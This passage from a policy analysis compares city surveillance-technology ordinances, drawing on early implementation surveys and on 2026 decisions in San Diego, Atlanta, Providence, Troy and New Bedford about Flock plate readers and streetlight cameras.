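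The changes to the text could be short. Oakland's definition includes technology that analyzes or processes information as well as technology that collects it. The City of Boston (2022) lists both predictive policing software and databases of surveillance data about identifiable people. Fort Collins, Colorado, is developing a policy that also covers the results of analysis. Its *Surveillance Definitions* counts information that a technology has "generated" or "derived" as surveillance data, so a risk score could qualify even if nobody collected it.

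These additions would close much of the gap for police software, but they could also cover too much other software. If Berkeley added "analyze" to its definition and removed the database exemption, the council might have to review routine payroll and permit systems. Requiring too many reports can create a backlog, as happened early on in Seattle. The law would need to focus on software that affects how officials treat particular people or neighborhoods.

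A separate law makes more sense for benefits, housing and hiring because the people affected need different protections. If software ranks someone too low for rental assistance, that person needs to know that software was used, see the information it used and have a person reconsider the decision. A limit on how long the city keeps the data won't help them much. Such a law could also cover agencies that a surveillance ordinance exempts, such as Nashville's housing agency, if the council has authority over them.

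The drawback is that a city would need a second review process, with staff who can judge whether a system has been tested adequately. Departments might also argue over which law applied, or describe a product in whatever way led to the easier review.

Cities could reduce that problem by assigning police analytics to the surveillance ordinance and decisions about services and jobs to the separate law. Some systems would still belong under both. For example, if a city used plate reader records to check whether recipients of local benefits lived there, the council should review the surveillance, and each recipient should be able to challenge the result. If the rules conflicted, the city could apply the more protective one, as Berkeley's police have proposed for their search software.

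## What studies and cases from other cities show

Four cities are too few to show how surveillance ordinances usually work. Researchers compared a larger group in 2020 and 2021, when most of the laws were less than four years old. Their surveys describe what the laws required and whether departments completed the paperwork. More recent decisions in San Diego, Atlanta, Providence and a few other cities are better evidence of how councils respond when the public turns against a technology.

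### Three early surveys

In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing*, Fidler (2020) looked for signs that 14 cities and counties were using their laws. Seven were active and four were not. Madison, Wisconsin, and New York City had passed their laws too recently to judge, and public documents did not show whether anyone was carrying out Nashville's. Fidler found that 50 to 60 percent had some form of active oversight within an average of two and a half years after passage. Seven of 14 is 50 percent, or 58 percent without the two newest laws.

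Among the places classed as "active", Oakland, Davis and Santa Clara County in California had approved acquisitions or use policies, required changes to policies and completed annual reports. Berkeley, Cambridge and San Francisco had so far only reported. The inactive places (Palo Alto, Somerville, Lawrence and Yellow Springs, Ohio) tended to be smaller, and Fidler thought their police might not have bought anything that needed review.

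S.T.O.P. looked more closely at a few places in February 2021. Oakland had approved seven technologies by then, and its privacy commission had rejected reports that lacked detail. After the commission debated police drones at three meetings, the city council allowed only drones whose capabilities fit the use policy and barred the police from buying them with city money. Cambridge's second annual report ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments. In October 2020, a council committee there asked for figures on ShotSpotter, including response times, arrests, and gunshots that residents reported but the sensors missed. The council voted to end the system more than five years later.

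Rebecca Williams compared 16 surveillance laws in April 2021 in the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*. Fifteen of the laws required annual reports, but she could find 2020 reports for only five places. Some of the documents she found were weak. BART, the Bay Area's transit system, called a tool cost-effective without comparing it with anything, and Seattle judged effects on equity only by the lack of complaints. Even so, Williams thought Seattle's reports were the most comprehensive and the easiest to find. For Nashville, she had to rely on EFF's Atlas of Surveillance, a public database, which listed drones, facial recognition and predictive policing there.

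| Survey | Laws compared | Some right to sue | Ban on nondisclosure agreements | Evidence of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidler, September 2020 | 14 | 8 | 3 | Seven places active |
| S.T.O.P., February 2021 | 15 | 10 | 4 | Examples from BART, Oakland and Cambridge |
| Belfer Center, April 2021 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 2020 annual reports found for five places |

The numbers differ partly because each survey covered a slightly different group, but the researchers also seem to have read some laws differently. S.T.O.P. says Cambridge provides a right to sue, which the city's April 2018 draft lacked. Both Fidler and S.T.O.P. say Nashville requires annual reports, although the text its council enacted in 2017 has no general reporting requirement. When using these surveys to learn about one city, it helps to check the ordinance too.

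### Nondisclosure agreements

A vendor may ask police to sign a nondisclosure agreement promising not to reveal details of its product. This may prevent a defendant from questioning the product's accuracy and a council from finding out how it works. Fidler considered this one of the cities' weakest areas. Only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned such agreements. S.T.O.P. counted Seattle as a fourth, but according to Fidler, Seattle and Berkeley only require the city to make any agreement public.

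From a published agreement, the council can learn that a vendor is keeping something secret, but not what it is. If a contract forbade the police to disclose how often a plate reader makes mistakes, Oakland's police could not sign it, but Berkeley's could. Berkeley councilmembers who knew about the clause could still refuse to approve the reader until the vendor dropped it.

Fidler argued that councils are better placed than courts to stop this secrecy. The Fourth Amendment doesn't give judges power over what a city promises its vendors, and federal courts took more than ten years to start consistently requiring warrants for cell site simulators. A council can ban secrecy clauses before anyone signs a contract, but councils proved "unexpectedly resistant" to doing so. They were more willing to let residents sue, even though council minutes showed that this provision was often among the most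 disputed.

### What the surveys did not measure

All three surveys relied mainly on the texts of laws and the documents that cities published. None measured whether police watched fewer people, misused less data or solved fewer crimes because of an ordinance. S.T.O.P. called for research on whether transparency leads to "reduced surveillance activity". Williams found no readily available evidence of how often, if ever, anyone had used the laws' penalties.

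These effects would be hard to study. Cities that pass surveillance ordinances probably differ politically from those that don't, so researchers who simply compare the two groups could mistake the effect of local politics for the effect of the law. The laws also change what researchers can see. If Seattle publishes a list of its surveillance technology and a neighboring city doesn't, Seattle may appear to have more of it. Comparing one city before and after its law has the same problem, because few departments kept a public list before a law required one.

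New York's law is a useful test of disclosure alone because the city council can't refuse a technology. In a 2022 review, the city's police inspector general found that the police department had published its policies but often used general, repetitive language and sometimes grouped different technologies in one document. S.T.O.P. had warned in 2021 that some places were submitting "opaque or boiler-plate responses".

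A law can also be weaker in practice than its text suggests. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in government AI, uses Oakland as an example. The city council must consider the privacy commission's recommendation before it approves a technology, but the commission had no full-time staff to get information from departments. A lawsuit also accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding requested documents. Fidler had ranked Oakland among the places with the most complete implementation.

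### Whether review legitimizes surveillance

Some opponents of police surveillance reject these ordinances. According to the Belfer Center post, they argue that a formal approval process reinforces the use of surveillance, which cities should prohibit instead. Stop LAPD Spying, a Los Angeles group, has called for an end to the CCOPS campaign. A camera network approved after a hearing and a vote may be harder to oppose than one the police bought quietly, even if the hearing changed nothing.

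The early record partly supported these critics. Williams found that Seattle, Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco, Santa Clara County and BART had all reviewed plate readers and appeared to have approved them. This worried her because of the technology's history of discrimination. None of the 16 laws had fully adopted the ACLU's language on disparate impact, and three did not mention discrimination at all.

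One reply is that a count of approvals leaves out whatever police decided not to propose. Another is that without an ordinance, police would often have bought the same technology and told the public less about it. S.T.O.P. gave a more qualified defense, saying that the ordinances need "secondary action by the public" to eliminate invasive tools, which means residents have to read the reports and use them to campaign. This defense is realistic, but it implies that the laws will have the least effect where nobody has time to do that.

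Williams suggested making departments prove that a surveillance technology is necessary before the council considers how to regulate it. Departments would also have to show why it was a better choice than other programs. Berkeley and Nashville partly do this by requiring findings on alternatives.

### Whether review delays useful tools

Police and some mayors complain that review keeps officers from using tools that would help them. San Francisco's voters sided with them in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. The city's 2019 ordinance had generally required the Board of Supervisors, its council, to approve a policy before the police used a new surveillance technology. The police may now use a new technology for up to a year before sending the board a policy, and can keep using it unless the board rejects that policy.

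Proposition E lets police keep using a technology if the board does nothing, whereas the old rule made them wait. Officers may already have relied on the technology for a year by the time supervisors vote.

San Diego made smaller changes to its law. It passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022, and officials soon complained that it covered too many routine tools for departments to review in time. Within two years the council had exempted more technologies and given departments more time to submit those they already used.

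The complaint about routine tools has some merit. Cambridge's reports covered Tweetdeck, a program for following posts on Twitter, and Williams wondered whether the city's social media policies could cover such tools instead. San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition rules after realizing that they covered city employees' iPhones. But a city can exempt harmless products, as Oakland tried to do, without letting police use every new technology for a year first.

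Delay also hinders the police less than its critics suggest. Seattle's departments kept using their existing tools while the city was years behind on its reports. Fourteen of the 16 laws in Williams's comparison had exceptions for situations such as emergencies, software patches or large events. The main drawback is that police get new technology later, and how much that matters depends on whether the technology works.

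### San Diego shuts down a second camera network

San Diego has shut down two camera networks in about six years. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reproduces a San Diego Union-Tribune article on both. PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, belongs to the coalition that campaigned against the cameras. The first network began about a decade ago, when the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would track traffic and find free parking spaces. The Sustainability Department proposed the streetlights, and the police took well over a year to realize that 3,000 of them contained cameras. Police began using the footage in 2018. After a public outcry, the city had shut off the whole system by late summer 2020.

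A purpose test like Seattle's might have excluded these streetlights at first, because the city bought them to manage traffic and parking. A capability test would have covered them before the police knew about the cameras.

The second network combined 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop using the plate readers. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that one contract, worth nearly $12 million, covered both technologies and could not be split. Councilmember Henry Foster III therefore moved to take up the cameras' use policy as well, and the council rejected the policy 5–2. Raul Campillo and Vivian Moreno, who had voted to end the plate readers, opposed rejecting it. A shared contract can force a council to keep or drop two technologies together, even if it reviews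 them separately.

Several San Diego City Council members changed their minds about the plate readers around the time it emerged that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Opponents also feared that the cameras would help federal immigration enforcement. Bowen's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (2026) reported that Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision, but by noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Police would keep recordings already saved as evidence, and the city was working with Flock to delete the rest.

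Both sides of the argument about legitimation can cite this case. The second network went up despite the city's surveillance ordinance and ran until late 2026. Homayra Yusufi of PANA said the cameras "never should have gone up in the first place". But the council rejected a use policy for the streetlight cameras, so a document meant to authorize surveillance also gave members a way to end it.

### Atlanta's new ordinance

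On December 7, 2026, Atlanta's city council unanimously passed an ordinance to regulate the city's cameras. It requires a public inventory, impact reports, use policies, regular audits and annual reports. According to Focal News' *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance* (2026), it also prohibits discriminatory use and creates a process for reviewing technology already in use.

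The council's role is less clear. In November, members debated a system with three levels of review, which would require public comment or full council approval before police deployed high-impact technology (Llerena, 2026, *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*). If only public comment were required, police could go ahead even if everyone objected. Writing for the ACLU of Georgia, Shedlock (2026) complained in *Atlantans Are Organizing Against Mass Surveillance. City Leaders Need to Listen* that the bill gave the mayor's office and the police a lot of say and the council little chance to check their work. Shedlock also objected that the bill had lost its remedies for improperly collected data and that its monthly audits seemed optional.

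Alleged misuse in the Atlanta area shows the need for audits. Several officers there have faced criminal charges or discipline for allegedly using Flock cameras for personal searches, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta City Council approves new Flock camera regulations despite privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier audit examined 115,578 plate reader searches by Atlanta police, and the department flagged 79 of them, about one in 1,460, for investigation. The city said these were not confirmed violations.

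An oversight panel will include councilmembers, community representatives and a technical expert chosen by the ACLU. The ACLU considers the process too weak, so it has to decide how far to take part. Its expert may catch problems that others would miss, but the city can also cite the ACLU's involvement to defend the cameras. Devin Franklin of the Southern Center for Human Rights criticized the ordinance more bluntly, saying that "half measures are not protection".

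### Plate reader bans and what they say about review

Other councils passed laws on plate readers alone, over their mayors' objections. In October 2026, the council in Troy, New York, overrode a veto of a law that restricts plate readers, according to WAMC's *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto* (2026). In November, the council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted 8–3 to override a veto of a ban on city use of Flock's readers. Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reported that the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August. The ban therefore mainly stopped the city from turning them back on.

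Providence's council voted 9–3 on December 3 to ban license plate readers. Mayor Brett Smiley promised to veto the ban but had not done so by December 7, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026). An override needs ten votes, one more than the ban received.

The Providence bill is broader than its name suggests. In November, *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting* (Ahlquist, 2026) reported that it covers any "camera, sensor, software, database, or related system" that automatically captures, searches or shares plate or vehicle location data for police work. The ban could therefore apply to a subscription to another city's plate records, a kind of data that surveillance ordinances often cover only in part. The bill exempts toll collection, parking access and traffic enforcement authorized by state law.

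Rhode Island's police chiefs argued that Providence's license plate readers help police across the state find missing people and stolen vehicles. They asked the city to keep the readers with "strong safeguards, clear policies and meaningful oversight". Critics who think review legitimizes surveillance could cite this as an example, because the chiefs offered oversight as a reason not to ban the cameras. Their proposal could also be a reasonable compromise if the council kept the power to end the program when police broke the rules.

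The three city councils all voted to restrict or ban plate readers within weeks of San Diego's vote, as controversy over Flock spread nationally. None of the three cities appears in the 2020 and 2021 surveys of places with surveillance ordinances. San Diego's council might therefore have ended its contract even without a review process, so the cancellation is only weak evidence that the process worked.

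Residents can spot a violation of a ban more easily than a missing approval. If Providence's ban takes effect, a resident who sees a police plate reader there will know that it is probably illegal, while a Berkeley resident who sees one could not easily tell whether the council had approved it. But a ban on plate readers doesn't cover other technologies, so if Providence's police later wanted drones, the ban would not require them to publish an impact report or ask for a council vote.
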